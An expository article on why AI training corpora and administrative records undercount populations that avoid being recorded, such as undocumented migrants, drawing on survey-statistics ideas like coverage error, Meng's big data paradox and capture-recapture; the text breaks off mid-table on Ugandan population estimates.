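# Correcting training data gaps for populations that avoid being recorded

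## People who avoid being recorded, and what a training corpus is

Artificial intelligence models learn from records. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from text that people have written. A predictive model in a hospital or welfare office learns from the files that institutions keep on the people they serve. Some people deliberately stay out of both. Undocumented migrants, people who inject illegal drugs, sex workers, and gay people in countries that punish homosexuality all have reason to fear what will happen if an official or neighbour identifies them. A model that learns from ordinary records therefore learns little from these people, and much of what it learns about them comes from the police officers, journalists and doctors who write about them.

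Survey statisticians faced this problem long before AI developers did, because a survey usually starts from a list, and people who avoid being recorded are not on it. Survey statistics provides most of the vocabulary and methods for estimating how many people are missing, but it does not settle whether anyone should fill a gap that exists because people were protecting themselves.

### What makes a population hidden

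The standard definition of a hidden population comes from the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn's *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (1997). A population is hidden if it has no sampling frame (a list or other source from which a researcher can draw a sample, such as an electoral roll or a patient register) and if publicly acknowledging membership is potentially threatening. Ordinary random sampling works badly for such populations because few members respond and those who do are not candid. Heckathorn proposed having members recruit one another.

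Hidden populations differ from groups that are merely absent in that being recorded threatens them. People with a rare genetic disease are so few that a general survey will miss nearly all of them, but patient registries list many of them, and most have no reason to deny the diagnosis. Nomadic herders and long-haul sailors are hard to reach because they are seldom home when an interviewer calls, which a larger travel budget can fix. Speakers of a language with little written text may number in the millions and answer every census, but documents in their language are scarce. Other people would gladly enter a record, but an institution turns them away, as when a bank demands an identity card they cannot get or an employer rejects everyone with a conviction.

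A rough test is to imagine that the threat disappeared overnight. Undocumented migrants would begin to appear in clinic files and tax rolls, while the herders and the rejected job applicants would be as absent as before. These groups therefore need different remedies. Paying people to transcribe and publish speech helps a language with few books, but the same effort could endanger an undocumented family. Much of the research on bias in AI concerns groups that are underrepresented but do not hide, so its results may not apply to those that do. An undocumented farm worker in California who speaks Mixtec, an Indigenous language of Mexico, may belong to several of these categories at once.

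### Staying away from institutions that keep files

People also hide through everyday decisions, such as whether to see a doctor or open an account. *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (Brayne, 2014) calls this behaviour system avoidance, which means staying away from institutions that keep formal records for fear that the authorities will use those records to find you. The fear had some basis. Under a US programme called Operation Talon, officials telephoned food-stamp recipients who had outstanding warrants, told them there was a problem with their benefits or that they were due a bonus, and arrested them when they came to the office. Brayne cites a count of more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006.

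Brayne hypothesised that people who had had contact with the police, courts or prisons would avoid hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools, all of which must keep records by law. They would be no less likely to volunteer or join a religious group, where people can take part without showing papers. This contrast served as a check, because if people with arrests were simply disorganised or distrusted everybody, they ought to have dropped out of church activities too.

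Brayne's main data came from Add Health, a nationally representative US survey that has followed a group of adolescents since the mid-1990s. In its third wave, 15,170 respondents aged 18 to 26 answered questions about police contact and their dealings with institutions, and roughly 19 percent had been stopped and questioned, arrested, convicted or incarcerated. Add Health's interviewers did not ask about bank accounts in the fourth wave, so Brayne used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which had about 9,000 respondents, to measure changes in banking.

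She first used a regression that adjusted for schooling, race and family background, and for self-reported drug use, theft, violence, gang membership and impulsiveness. Second, she compared people who had at least been arrested with matched people who had not but seemed equally likely to have been. Third, she followed the same individuals between waves, which removes the effect of any trait that stays constant. The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a ratio of 1.31 means that the odds of going without are 31 percent higher for people with criminal justice contact.

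| What respondents went without | Regression with controls | Matched analysis | Same person over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care they thought they needed | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| A bank account | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| School or work (work only, over time) | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| Volunteering | 0.91 (not significant) | 0.95 (not significant) | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Religious group activities | 1.08 (not significant) | 1.18 (not significant) | 1.07 (not significant) |

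The results fit Brayne's prediction, though less cleanly than the word "null" suggests. In the matched analysis, the odds ratio for religious groups (1.18) is nearly the same as the one for medical care (1.19), and only the medical care ratio is statistically significant, because its estimate is more precise. Comparing the same people over time shows a much clearer difference between the two kinds of institution. Brayne also reports that the probability of going without needed care was 22 percent among people with no contact and 30 percent among those with contact. That gap is wider than the regression implies, since an odds ratio of 1.31 applied to a base of 22 percent gives about 27 percent. The odds ratios are therefore safer to use than the probabilities.

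More serious contact did not consistently go with more avoidance. People whom the police had only stopped had 33 percent higher odds of going without care, while people who had been in prison or jail had an estimated 10 percent higher odds, which was not statistically significant. A result in Brayne's notes is harder to reconcile with the theory. Criminal justice contact did not predict lower use of food stamps or cash welfare, even though welfare offices keep files as thorough as any hospital's. Brayne suggests that public assistance may work differently, but the data could not show how.

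These findings don't establish motive, because nobody asked respondents why they stayed away. Employment is the weakest evidence of avoidance, since employers screen out people with records, and that would produce the same numbers. Medical care is stronger evidence, because doctors may not refuse a patient over an arrest and the models adjusted for health insurance. The Add Health survey itself keeps records on people, and Brayne notes that those most determined to avoid being recorded are not in it, so her estimates are probably too low.

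### What later studies changed

Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, returned to the Add Health data to test a narrower version of the theory, drawn from ethnographies, that avoidance is specific to young Black and Latino men in segregated neighbourhoods. They found avoidance among all men with criminal justice contact, and little sign that it varied by place. Some people evidently respond to the police by becoming more visible, since low-level contact was associated with more activism among all men, and men of colour with contact were more likely to volunteer than white men with contact.

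Interviews provide a stronger challenge. For *Bounded Engagement and Institutional Interdependency*, Denver, Navarro and Brunson (2026) interviewed 97 formerly incarcerated adults in Massachusetts about banks, medical care and jobs, usually for 90 minutes to three hours. They distinguished several explanations that survey data combine: formal exclusion by law or policy, a free choice to do without, paperwork and cost that wear people down, and avoidance out of fear of surveillance. Almost everyone dealt with at least one formal institution. Those who did not mostly described practical obstacles, such as too little money for a bank's minimum balance. Avoidance was rare and specific. One man, for example, stayed off the books because he expected the state to take child support from his wages.

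How far this counts against Brayne depends on who agreed to be interviewed. Of the 97, 42 came through a city office for people returning from prison, and all of them travelled to a university campus to be recorded on tape. Denver and colleagues recognised the risk of missing people who avoid records and recruited the rest by other routes, but someone who fears all record-keeping is unlikely to volunteer for such a study. Massachusetts also handles much of the health insurance paperwork that individuals would otherwise do, which should make medical care easier to use there than elsewhere. Even so, the interviews make it hard to treat every missing record as deliberate avoidance. For people leaving prison, ordinary obstacles may account for more of the gap than fear does.

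Denver and colleagues also draw on a 2019 study by the sociologist Kelley Fong of low-income mothers who feared child protective services. The mothers rarely avoided clinics and schools altogether, but they withheld information when they went, a strategy Fong called selective visibility. A dataset built from such visits includes the mothers but not what they withheld, and a count of patients would not reveal the gap.

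Fear plays a larger part among migrants. *Health Care Sanctuaries* (Makhlouf, 2021) applies Brayne's concept to noncitizens. Migration researchers usually call their withdrawal from services a chilling effect. It extends to people who are legally entitled to care, including US citizens with an undocumented relative. Some undocumented people pass up chances to legalise their status because they judge it less risky to stay unknown to the immigration system. Brayne's contrast between institutions seems to recur here. *Legal status disparities in preventive care usage among Latino immigrants in California* (2025) compares flu shots, which a pharmacy may give without asking for identification, with mammograms, which mostly require a hospital. Hospitals are also less familiar and harder to get into, so fear may not explain all of that difference.

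### When policy drives people out of the files

People's incentive to hide depends on how governments use their records. A major recent example comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the states run jointly with a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. For years that agency told applicants that it would not use their information for immigration enforcement. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes how that assurance ended. In July 2025 the agency agreed to let selected staff of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) search Medicaid data for names, addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers, and the agreement's text did not limit the search to noncitizens. A federal court blocked the sharing in 20 states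 that August. In December it allowed sharing in the plaintiff states, by then 22, but only of basic details about people not lawfully present. The agreement could take full effect in the other states.

Even the narrow version may be hard to carry out, because the Medicaid files that researchers see have no field that identifies undocumented people. The limits have not held well in practice either. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reported from court filings that Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data on millions of people, and that ICE had passed it to Palantir, a data analytics company. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, the judge in the states' case was unsure how the order applied to people with temporary protection from deportation as childhood arrivals. The administration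 removed other safeguards at the same time. *Do No Harm* (Hagood, 2025) describes its withdrawal of a 1993 policy that had restricted immigration arrests in places such as hospitals. Brayne had cited the tax authority's refusal to share data with ICE as a model for other agencies, but KFF reported that by January 2026 the administration had directed the tax authority to share data.

Several groups of researchers measured how many people stayed away. *As Immigration Enforcement Increased in L.A., Foreign-Born Patients Made Fewer ER Visits* (Millman, 2026) summarises work by Sarah Axeen and colleagues on three public hospitals in Los Angeles County. In the four weeks after large enforcement operations began in June 2025, emergency visits by foreign-born patients fell by more than 20 percent relative to visits by US-born patients. By October the gap was 10 percent. Admission rates rose relative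 to those of US-born patients, by 4.8 percentage points for patients born in Mexico and by 5.1 points for those born in Central or South America. The hospitals' records for those months therefore contain fewer foreign-born patients than usual, and sicker ones, so treating the records as a representative sample would misstate both the number of patients and their health.

Kellner (2026) reported in *Pediatric no-shows increased during ICE surge in Chicago* that Latine and Spanish-speaking families became significantly more likely to cancel or miss children's appointments during the enforcement surge. One Chicago clinic that serves many undocumented patients told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs that missed appointments had risen 17 percent in a year.

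Enrolment changed less than visits did. Ong, Luebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, tracked the part of California's Medicaid programme that mainly covers undocumented adults. Enrolment there fell by 4.8 percent in the second half of 2025, compared with 2.3 percent for other adults. Of the loss of about 70,000 people, they attribute 33,400 to the general trend and at most 13,700 to possible ICE arrests. They consider the remaining 22,900, about 1.6 percent of the 1.45 million people enrolled in June, consistent with a chilling effect. However, they note that other factors could explain part of it, including the governor's proposal in May 2025 to close the programme to new undocumented adults.

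None of these studies isolates the effect of data sharing. Agents were on the streets and could enter hospitals, so a family that stays at home may be more afraid of encountering them than of having its records shared. The best evidence on fear of data sharing is a 2025 survey by KFF and the New York Times, conducted before the agency gave public notice of its plans. In that survey, 51 percent of immigrant adults were very or somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might pass their information to immigration authorities. Fourteen percent of immigrant adults, and 48 percent of those likely to be undocumented, said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration worries.

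Some people keep avoiding records even after a policy is reversed. During the first Trump administration, a rule allowed the government to count Medicaid use against applicants for permanent residence. KFF Health News found that some families went on avoiding benefits after courts blocked the rule and President Biden rescinded it. Old records also remain. Andrew Cohen, a lawyer with Health Law Advocates in Massachusetts, pointed out in WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* that the government probably already has the details of people on Medicaid, so staying enrolled may add no risk. If families reason that way, the files will still include people who enrolled when they felt safe but will be missing those who would have joined later.

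### Three cases that strain the definition

Describing someone as "missing from the data" is meaningful only if the data is specified. For example, a man with a thick police file and no bank account is missing from bank data but heavily present in arrest data, and a model trained on arrests will have more information about him than about his neighbours. He practises system avoidance, but the group "people with a criminal record" fails Heckathorn's first condition because the police have a list of its members, although a researcher who cannot get that list may be no better off than if it did not exist.

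People who use heroin are a hidden population because no list covers them and exposure can lead to arrest or losing custody of a child. Some of their testimony is still available online. A user who posts every day on a forum under a pseudonym has written thousands of words that a company may copy into its training data. But no one knows how many people wrote such posts, or how the users who post differ from those who never do.

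All of a woman's friends may know that she is undocumented while her government does not. She still fully belongs to a hidden population, because Heckathorn's condition concerns only public acknowledgement. Her openness with her friends also makes it possible to reach people like her through their peers.

The definition still holds in these cases if it describes groups rather than individuals. Whether a particular person is missing from a particular set of records is a separate question, and for AI the answer depends on how developers assemble those records and what they do with them.

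### What a model learns from

A training corpus is the collection of text or records used to train a model. For a large language model, it is mostly web pages, plus books, scientific papers, computer code and other text. Developers gather the pages with automatic crawlers, remove duplicates, and run pretraining filters, which are rules or classifiers for choosing which documents to keep.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model reads this text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every position estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. Its error at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that follows. The error is about 0.7 if p is 0.5 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions or more, slightly to lower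 the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model ends up with a compressed record of which words follow which, and to predict well it has to learn a great deal about the world those words describe.

A token counts the same whoever wrote it, so a group's influence depends on how much text by or about its members is in the corpus, not on their share of the population. A police department that publishes ten thousand press releases on drug arrests has more influence than a hundred drug users who together wrote three pages.

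A newly pretrained model continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then on human feedback. Usually, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score r. The scores are fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. Many developers now have AI models do part of the rating, and also train on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

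This kind of feedback mostly changes how a model uses what it learned from the corpus, and is a poor way to add knowledge the corpus lacked. It also lets a new group of people, the raters, influence the model with their judgement. Firms that pay raters commonly ask for an identity document and payment details, so people who avoid records would be inclined to refuse such formal work.

A predictive model built on administrative records learns from a table with one row per person. In Medicaid data, the columns would include age, sex, race and ethnicity, periods of enrolment, and every service a provider billed for. The developers pick an outcome to predict, such as whether the person is admitted to hospital within the next year, and fit a function f that turns the other columns into a prediction. They choose f to minimize the average error over all n rows, (1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where xᵢ is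 person i's data in those other columns and yᵢ is what happened to them. Someone who never enrolled has no row and adds nothing to the sum. If a person enrolled but then avoided care out of fear, their row looks much like that of a healthy person who didn't need a doctor.

The two kinds of model therefore have different gaps. A table of patients is missing people, and an outside estimate of the population can sometimes show how many are missing. A text corpus may contain millions of mentions of undocumented migrants or sex workers but very little that they wrote.

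## Coverage error and how to estimate its size

Coverage error arises when a sampling frame omits part of the target population and that part differs from the rest. Its size depends on how many people are missing and on how much they differ from the people on record.

Let m be the missing share of the population. Let p_c be the average of some answer among the covered people, and p_m the average among the missing ones. The true average p mixes the two in proportion to their numbers:

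p = (1 − m) p_c + m p_m

An analyst who has only the records will report p_c. Subtracting the true average from that figure leaves the bias:

p_c − p = m (p_c − p_m)

In a hypothetical group, 5 percent of members write publicly about their lives. Sixty percent of the writers trust hospitals, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. A person who read everything the group had published would conclude that 60 percent of its members trust hospitals. The true figure is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 20, or 22 percent. The bias is 0.95 × (60 − 20), or 38 percentage points, and it would be the same whether the group had two thousand members or two million.

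A large missing share causes little error when the missing people resemble the others. If 59 percent of the non-writers trusted hospitals, the published text would be off by less than one point. In hidden populations a difference is likely on at least some questions, because whatever keeps people out of the records may also affect their answers. A woman who fears that a hospital will pass on her address may avoid posting about her life for the same reason. Writers and non-writers may hardly differ in what they cook, so the same text can be badly biased on one subject and accurate on another. The direction of the bias can also vary. If most of the people who write have a grievance against a hospital, their text will understate trust.

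The best-known failure of this kind is the *Literary Digest* magazine's poll before the 1936 US presidential election. According to *balance* (2023), which introduces software for adjusting biased samples, the magazine forecast the wrong result because it chose its sampling frame without regard to who the voters were. The margin of error that pollsters usually publish doesn't account for this error. It measures only the chance variation between random samples, so it would shrink towards zero as the magazine sent more ballots to the wrong list.

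### Exclusion, coverage error and nonresponse

Surveys lose people at several stages. Lynn (2025), in *Why are some people missing from UK surveys?*, separates exclusion by design, coverage error and nonresponse.

Exclusion by design happens when researchers define their target population more narrowly than the population they describe. The UK's National Travel Survey reported that "people" made 739 trips on average in 2020, but it excluded anyone living in a prison, barracks or nursing home. Coverage error happens when the frame omits people who belong to the target population. A researcher who takes addresses from the UK's electoral registers will miss every home where nobody has registered to vote, and so reach too few foreign nationals, young adults, members of ethnic minorities and poorer people. Nonresponse happens when someone selected from the frame is out, cannot take part or refuses.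 The response rate of the UK's Labour Force Survey fell from over 80 percent in the 1980s to under 15 percent in mid-2023, and the statistics office suspended its survey-based figures for four months.

The bias formula applies to all of these, with m standing for whichever people are absent, but researchers can learn more about m in some cases than in others. Interviewers count refusals and unopened doors, so the nonresponse rate is known. A sampling frame has no record of the people it omits, so finding out how many there are requires a second source.

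A member of a hidden population can be lost at any stage. An undocumented man who rents a converted garage may have no listed address. If the main house is listed, his landlord may not mention him, or he may not open the door to a stranger. He may also answer and say he is a citizen. Statisticians call this measurement error because he is in the data with a false answer, and the coverage formula does not include it. The same problem arises with the mothers in Kelley Fong's study, who went to clinics but withheld information there.

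Britain's 1991 census may show avoidance on a national scale. The government had recently introduced the Community Charge, a local tax on each person instead of each property, which gave people a reason to keep their names off official lists. The census missed an estimated 572,000 people, about 1 percent of the population, and missed young men in inner cities most often. Many blamed the tax, though Lynn leaves open how much of the undercount it explains.

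### Treating a corpus as a survey

Several researchers have carried this vocabulary over to machine learning. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) describes a proposal to treat a training set as a sample from a population and a trained model's parameters as estimates, so that errors in who is in the sample become errors in the model. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) likens the gaps in a language model's training text to the survey researcher's problem with sampling frames. Its examples are rural people and speakers of minority languages, who are underrepresented but mostly do not hide. A rough translation looks like this:

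| In a survey | In a text corpus | In administrative records |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The people a model's answers will be about | Everyone a programme is meant to serve |
| Sampling frame | The sites a crawler can reach | The enrolment list |
| Coverage error | People who publish nothing on those sites | People who never enrol |
| Nonresponse | Users of a site who stay silent on the subject | Enrolled people who stop coming |
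| Measurement error | Posts that hide or exaggerate | Symptoms a patient conceals |

The survey concept of coverage error fits text data least well. In *TED-On*, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) compare surveys with social media research, where the platform takes the place of the sampling frame. They point out that users who censor themselves until they leave no relevant trace are indistinguishable from people who never joined. Survey researchers can tell a refusal from a missing address because they send invitations, but nobody invites people to contribute to a web crawl, so it contains no record of who declined. Pretraining filters then remove many pages, a loss that has no close counterpart in a survey.

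A corpus counts documents rather than people, so prolific writers carry more weight in it than they would in a survey. Sen and colleagues warn that researchers cannot assume a set of posts came from equally productive authors. In the invented group, suppose that each writer who trusts hospitals publishes ten posts and each of the other writers publishes two. For every 100 writers, 600 of the 680 posts would then express trust. That is about 88 percent, compared with 60 percent of the writers and 22 percent of the group. Of the 66-point error, 38 points come from coverage. The other 28 come from unequal output, and finding more silent members would not reduce them.

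A corpus also mixes text by members of the target population with text by outsiders. When a sampling frame includes outsiders, survey statisticians call it overcoverage and usually try to remove them. In text about people who inject drugs, most of the writers may be outsiders, and a crawler cannot tell them from members.

The hardest difference to repair is that nobody declared a target population. A web crawl records the web fairly well, and it has a coverage error only in relation to some claim about people. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which concerns collections of questions put to chatbots, argues that what matters is the fit between how a corpus was produced and the inference someone wants to draw from it. When a hospital manager asks a model how undocumented patients feel about clinics, the manager has chosen a target population, probably without noticing, and the training data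 now has a coverage error in relation to those patients.

The coverage formula applies within a group just as it does to a whole country, even when the data are used to train a model rather than to conduct a poll. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) compares surveys with the labelling work that people do for AI developers, and notes that the two have different goals. A survey estimates what proportion of a population holds some view. Developers collect labels so that a model can learn patterns and predict new cases, and for that the proportions matter less. Much the same is true of web text, since a language model can answer a question about undocumented patients without knowing how many there are. But it does need to learn how those patients feel, and the only patients it can learn from are the few who wrote. The formula describes only the error in the text, and after later training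 a model's answers may be further from the truth or closer to it.

### Why a larger dataset does not fix the error

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) showed that collecting more data, as developers often do in response to a gap, achieves little when the reason people are in the data is related to what they would say.

His result is an identity that takes only a few lines to derive. Give each of the N people in a population a marker R, equal to 1 if the data include that person and 0 if not, and let Y be the person's answer. The recorded fraction f is the number of people recorded divided by N. The average answer among recorded people, minus the average among everyone, equals the covariance of R and Y divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting gives

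error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population. Since this is only algebra, it holds for any dataset in which the recorded answers are true. It also agrees with the coverage formula. In the hospital example f is 0.05, σ is about 0.41 and ρ is about 0.21, and their product is again 38 points.

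To see what such data are worth, compare them with a simple random sample of k people, whose typical error is about σ/√k. The two errors are equal when

k = f / ((1 − f) ρ²)

and this k is the effective sample size. Suppose an agency has records on one million people out of ten million, and the correlation between being on record and the answer is 0.05. Then k is (0.1/0.9) × 400, or about 44, so the million records estimate the average no better than 44 people drawn at random would. On a question that splits the population evenly, the error is 7.5 percentage points, but the usual formula for a million answers gives a margin of error of a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

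A correlation of 0.05 is more than 150 times larger than the correlation of about 0.0003 that random sampling from ten million people typically produces, though most social scientists would hardly mention it. If a dataset covers 1 percent of a population that is evenly split on a question, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.10, even if everybody in the dataset gives the same answer.

The formula can be used to compare remedies. If the agency recorded another four million people and the correlation stayed at 0.05, the effective sample size would rise from 44 to 400. Reducing the correlation by a fifth would raise it to 69 without adding any records. For the invented group, where 5 percent write and the correlation is 0.21, the effective sample size is about 1.2, so everything its members have published is roughly as informative about the group's trust in hospitals as one answer from a member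 picked at random.

Meng used a large survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies the same identity to machine learning to warn that adding training data can make results worse. This application is partly an analogy, because the identity covers population averages and Meng set aside the harder problem of predictions about individuals.

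### Vaccine surveys with a known right answer

Nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, since R equals 1 for every person in the data. The calculation also needs a true count from an outside source, and such counts are rare. One exists for COVID-19 vaccination, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected figures on the doses that states administered.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC figures. Each survey asked US adults whether they had had a vaccine. The surveys were not designed to study hidden populations, and the people they missed were mostly ordinary adults who were harder to reach or less inclined to answer.

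| Survey | Typical number of responses | Where respondents came from | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Addresses for which the Census Bureau had an email or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who were offline | 4.2 points |

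By the end of May, the Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70 percent, while the CDC's figure was 53 percent, according to a Harvard news article (2021). A random sample of nine people would typically be off by about as much, and Bradley and colleagues estimated the survey's effective sample size in April at less than 10. The smallest survey's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and missed the CDC figure.

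Statistical adjustment did not remove the large surveys' errors. The Facebook team weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education or race, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau also weighted by education and race, but its survey still overestimated uptake by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues then reweighted one wave of the small survey by age and gender alone, as the Facebook team had done. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey. Most of the difference evidently came from how the organisers had recruited people. Small surveys are not always more accurate, though. Two of three others that the researchers checked also missed the CDC figure.

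Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, objected to an earlier version of this analysis in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but argued that they had built it to detect changes and compare places. If the bias is about the same every week, subtracting one week's estimate from the next removes it. By early May the survey ranked the states in a similar order to the CDC's data (a rank correlation of 0.8), and by summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to do as well. They also objected that the identity treats every answer as true, and so attributes errors from false answers to sampling. Bradley and colleagues replied that the bias had grown over time, and that both large surveys had overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

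In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found that vaccination estimates from India's Facebook survey were off by 37 percentage points on average. The survey had about 25,000 responses a week, but its median effective sample size was 2. Only 40 percent of Indian adults were active on Facebook, and 74 percent of the weighted respondents had been to college, compared with 13 percent of adults in the census. Estimates of change over time were more accurate in both India and the United States, as were US estimates of the gap between men and women.

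A dataset that is useless for measuring a level can still track a trend, provided that the same kinds of people stay missing. With hidden populations, that condition is likely to fail when the trend matters most. When foreign-born patients stayed away from Los Angeles hospitals in June 2025, the make-up of the hospitals' records changed within weeks. An analyst who assumed a constant bias would have concluded that illness had fallen, when patients were staying away out of fear.

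### Missing at random or not

How well existing records can substitute for missing ones depends on why those records are missing. Statisticians sort the reasons into three categories, which date from Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. Let Y be the answer of interest, X what the analyst knows about everyone (such as age and region), and R whether a person is recorded.

Data are missing completely at random if the chance of being recorded is the same for everyone, whatever their X and Y. A server fault that wipes every tenth file comes close if the files are stored in no particular order. The remaining files are then a fair sample.

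Data are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the chance of being recorded depends on X but not on Y once X is fixed. For example, older people may write less online, but among people of the same age, those who trust hospitals may write as much as those who do not. The raw text then overrepresents the young, but an analyst who knows the group's age structure can correct for this by calculating the average at each age and weighting it by that age's share of the group.

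Data are missing not at random if the chance of being recorded still depends on the missing values after the analyst has accounted for everything observed. For example, among women of the same age, region and income, those who distrust hospitals write less. Adjusting for those three variables will not remove the bias, because the analyst has no measure of distrust. System avoidance causes this problem whenever the research question relates to the fear that makes people avoid being recorded.

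*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) simulated each kind of missingness in ordinary opinion surveys, then tried to fill the gaps with language models and with established methods. One standard method borrows answers from similar respondents and attaches an interval to each estimate. These intervals contained the truth about as often as they should when data were missing at random, and did so too rarely mainly when data were missing not at random. The researchers could check this because they had created the gaps and knew the missing answers.

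The recorded data alone can't show whether data are missing at random or missing not at random. Suppose a group has 1,000 members of the same age and region, and 50 of them are on record, 30 of whom trust hospitals. If 570 of the other 950 also trust hospitals, the rate is again 60 percent and the data are missing at random. If 190 of them do, the rate is 20 percent and the data are missing not at random. The file contains the same 50 rows in both cases, so no test run on it can tell them apart. An analyst can sometimes rule out "missing completely at random" by showing that the people on record are younger than the population as a whole. To choose between the other two categories, the analyst has to find some of the missing people or argue from knowledge of why they stayed away.

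Even when data are missing at random, the usual corrections work only if every kind of person had some chance of being recorded. *Measuring GEO Visibility* calls this the overlap condition. If no one who fears deportation ever posts, an analyst has no posts from this group to count more heavily. The paper also cautions that an empty category in a limited sample does not prove the chance was zero.

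### What the worst case still allows

An analyst can bound the share of a population that trusts hospitals without assuming anything about the people missing from the data. Let m be the missing share of the population and p_c the share of recorded people who trust hospitals. The true share is at least (1 − m) p_c, if none of the missing people trust hospitals, and at most (1 − m) p_c + m, if all of them do. The distance between these bounds is m, however many records there are.

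If 90 percent of a group is on record and 60 percent of those people trust hospitals, the true figure for the whole group lies between 54 and 64 percent, which may be precise enough for a decision. At 50 percent coverage, the range is 30 to 80 percent. For the invented group, with 5 percent coverage, it is 3 to 98 percent, so the text rules out almost no possible answers.

Assumptions about the silent members narrow the range. If they trust hospitals no more than the writers do, which is plausible when fear is the reason for their silence, the upper bound falls from 98 to 60 percent. At least four in ten members would then distrust hospitals or have no view. But a wrong assumption can narrow the range around the wrong answer. If the analyst assumes that silent members differ from the writers by no more than 20 points, the range becomes 41 to 79 percent, which looks informative but excludes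 the true figure of 22 percent.

### Estimating how many people are missing

The bounds and the bias formula both require m, and calculating m requires the size of the whole group. When no list of the group exists, researchers often estimate its size by capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count fish and birds.

Suppose that a clinic's list has 200 members of a group, an outreach charity's list has 150, and 30 people are on both. The clinic has therefore seen 30 of the charity's 150 people, or 20 percent. If the charity's people are typical of the whole group, the clinic has seen 20 percent of everybody, and its 200 patients imply a total of 1,000. In symbols,

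N = M × C / R

where M and C are the lengths of the two lists and R here is the number of people on both. The two lists together contain 320 different people, so 680 are on neither and the missing share is 68 percent.

If the population includes another 1,000 members who avoid every list, the true total is 2,000. The clinic still has 200 names and the charity 150, with 30 on both lists, so the formula still returns 1,000. The real missing share is 84 percent, but the discrepancy can't be detected from the lists. Capture-recapture estimates how many people could have appeared on the lists but happened not to, and it leaves out people who had no chance of appearing.

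The problem remains even if they have a small chance of being listed. Suppose the additional 1,000 people are a tenth as likely as the others to be on each list. The clinic's list grows to 220 and the charity's to 165, but the overlap stays at about 30 because hardly any of them are on both. The estimate rises only to about 1,200.

Errors can also come from a link between the lists. If the clinic refers patients to the charity, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too small. With 60 names in common, the same two lists would imply a group of 500. If people choose one service or the other, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too large. A third list allows statisticians to model some of these links, but it cannot reveal people who avoid all three. *Hidden population size estimation from respondent-driven sampling* (Crawford, Wu and Heimer, 2015) observes that the method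 needs independent random samples of the group, which researchers can rarely get.

In the network scale-up method, researchers ask members of the general public about the people they know. If group members make up 0.2 percent of all the people whom respondents know, and the country has five million inhabitants, the group's estimated size is 10,000. This method can count people who appear on no list, but only if their acquaintances know that they belong to the group.

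Applying capture-recapture to text would be harder still. A researcher could treat two forums as two lists, but people use different pseudonyms on each, so the overlap is unknown. Even if every account could be matched to a person, the method would at best estimate the number of people who post somewhere.

### Mirrors and key chains in Uganda

In 2017, Apodaca, Doshi and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate the numbers of female sex workers in 11 Ugandan towns and men who have sex with men in seven (*Capture-Recapture Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, 2019). Both groups are hidden populations in Heckathorn's sense because Uganda criminalises sex work and sex between men.

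To avoid writing down names, the researchers marked people with gifts. Members of each group visited known meeting places and gave hand mirrors to the women and key chains to the men, each printed with a distinctive phrase. About a week later, other members went to the same towns and asked the people they met whether they had received a gift. They asked anyone who said yes to show it or, failing that, to pick it out from a sheet of 10 to 15 pictures.

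The estimates depended heavily on which answers counted as a recapture:

| Town and group | Gifts accepted | People met in second round | Showed the gift | Estimate | Showed or identified it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tororo, women | 59 | 146 | 3 | 2,872 | 16 | 539 |
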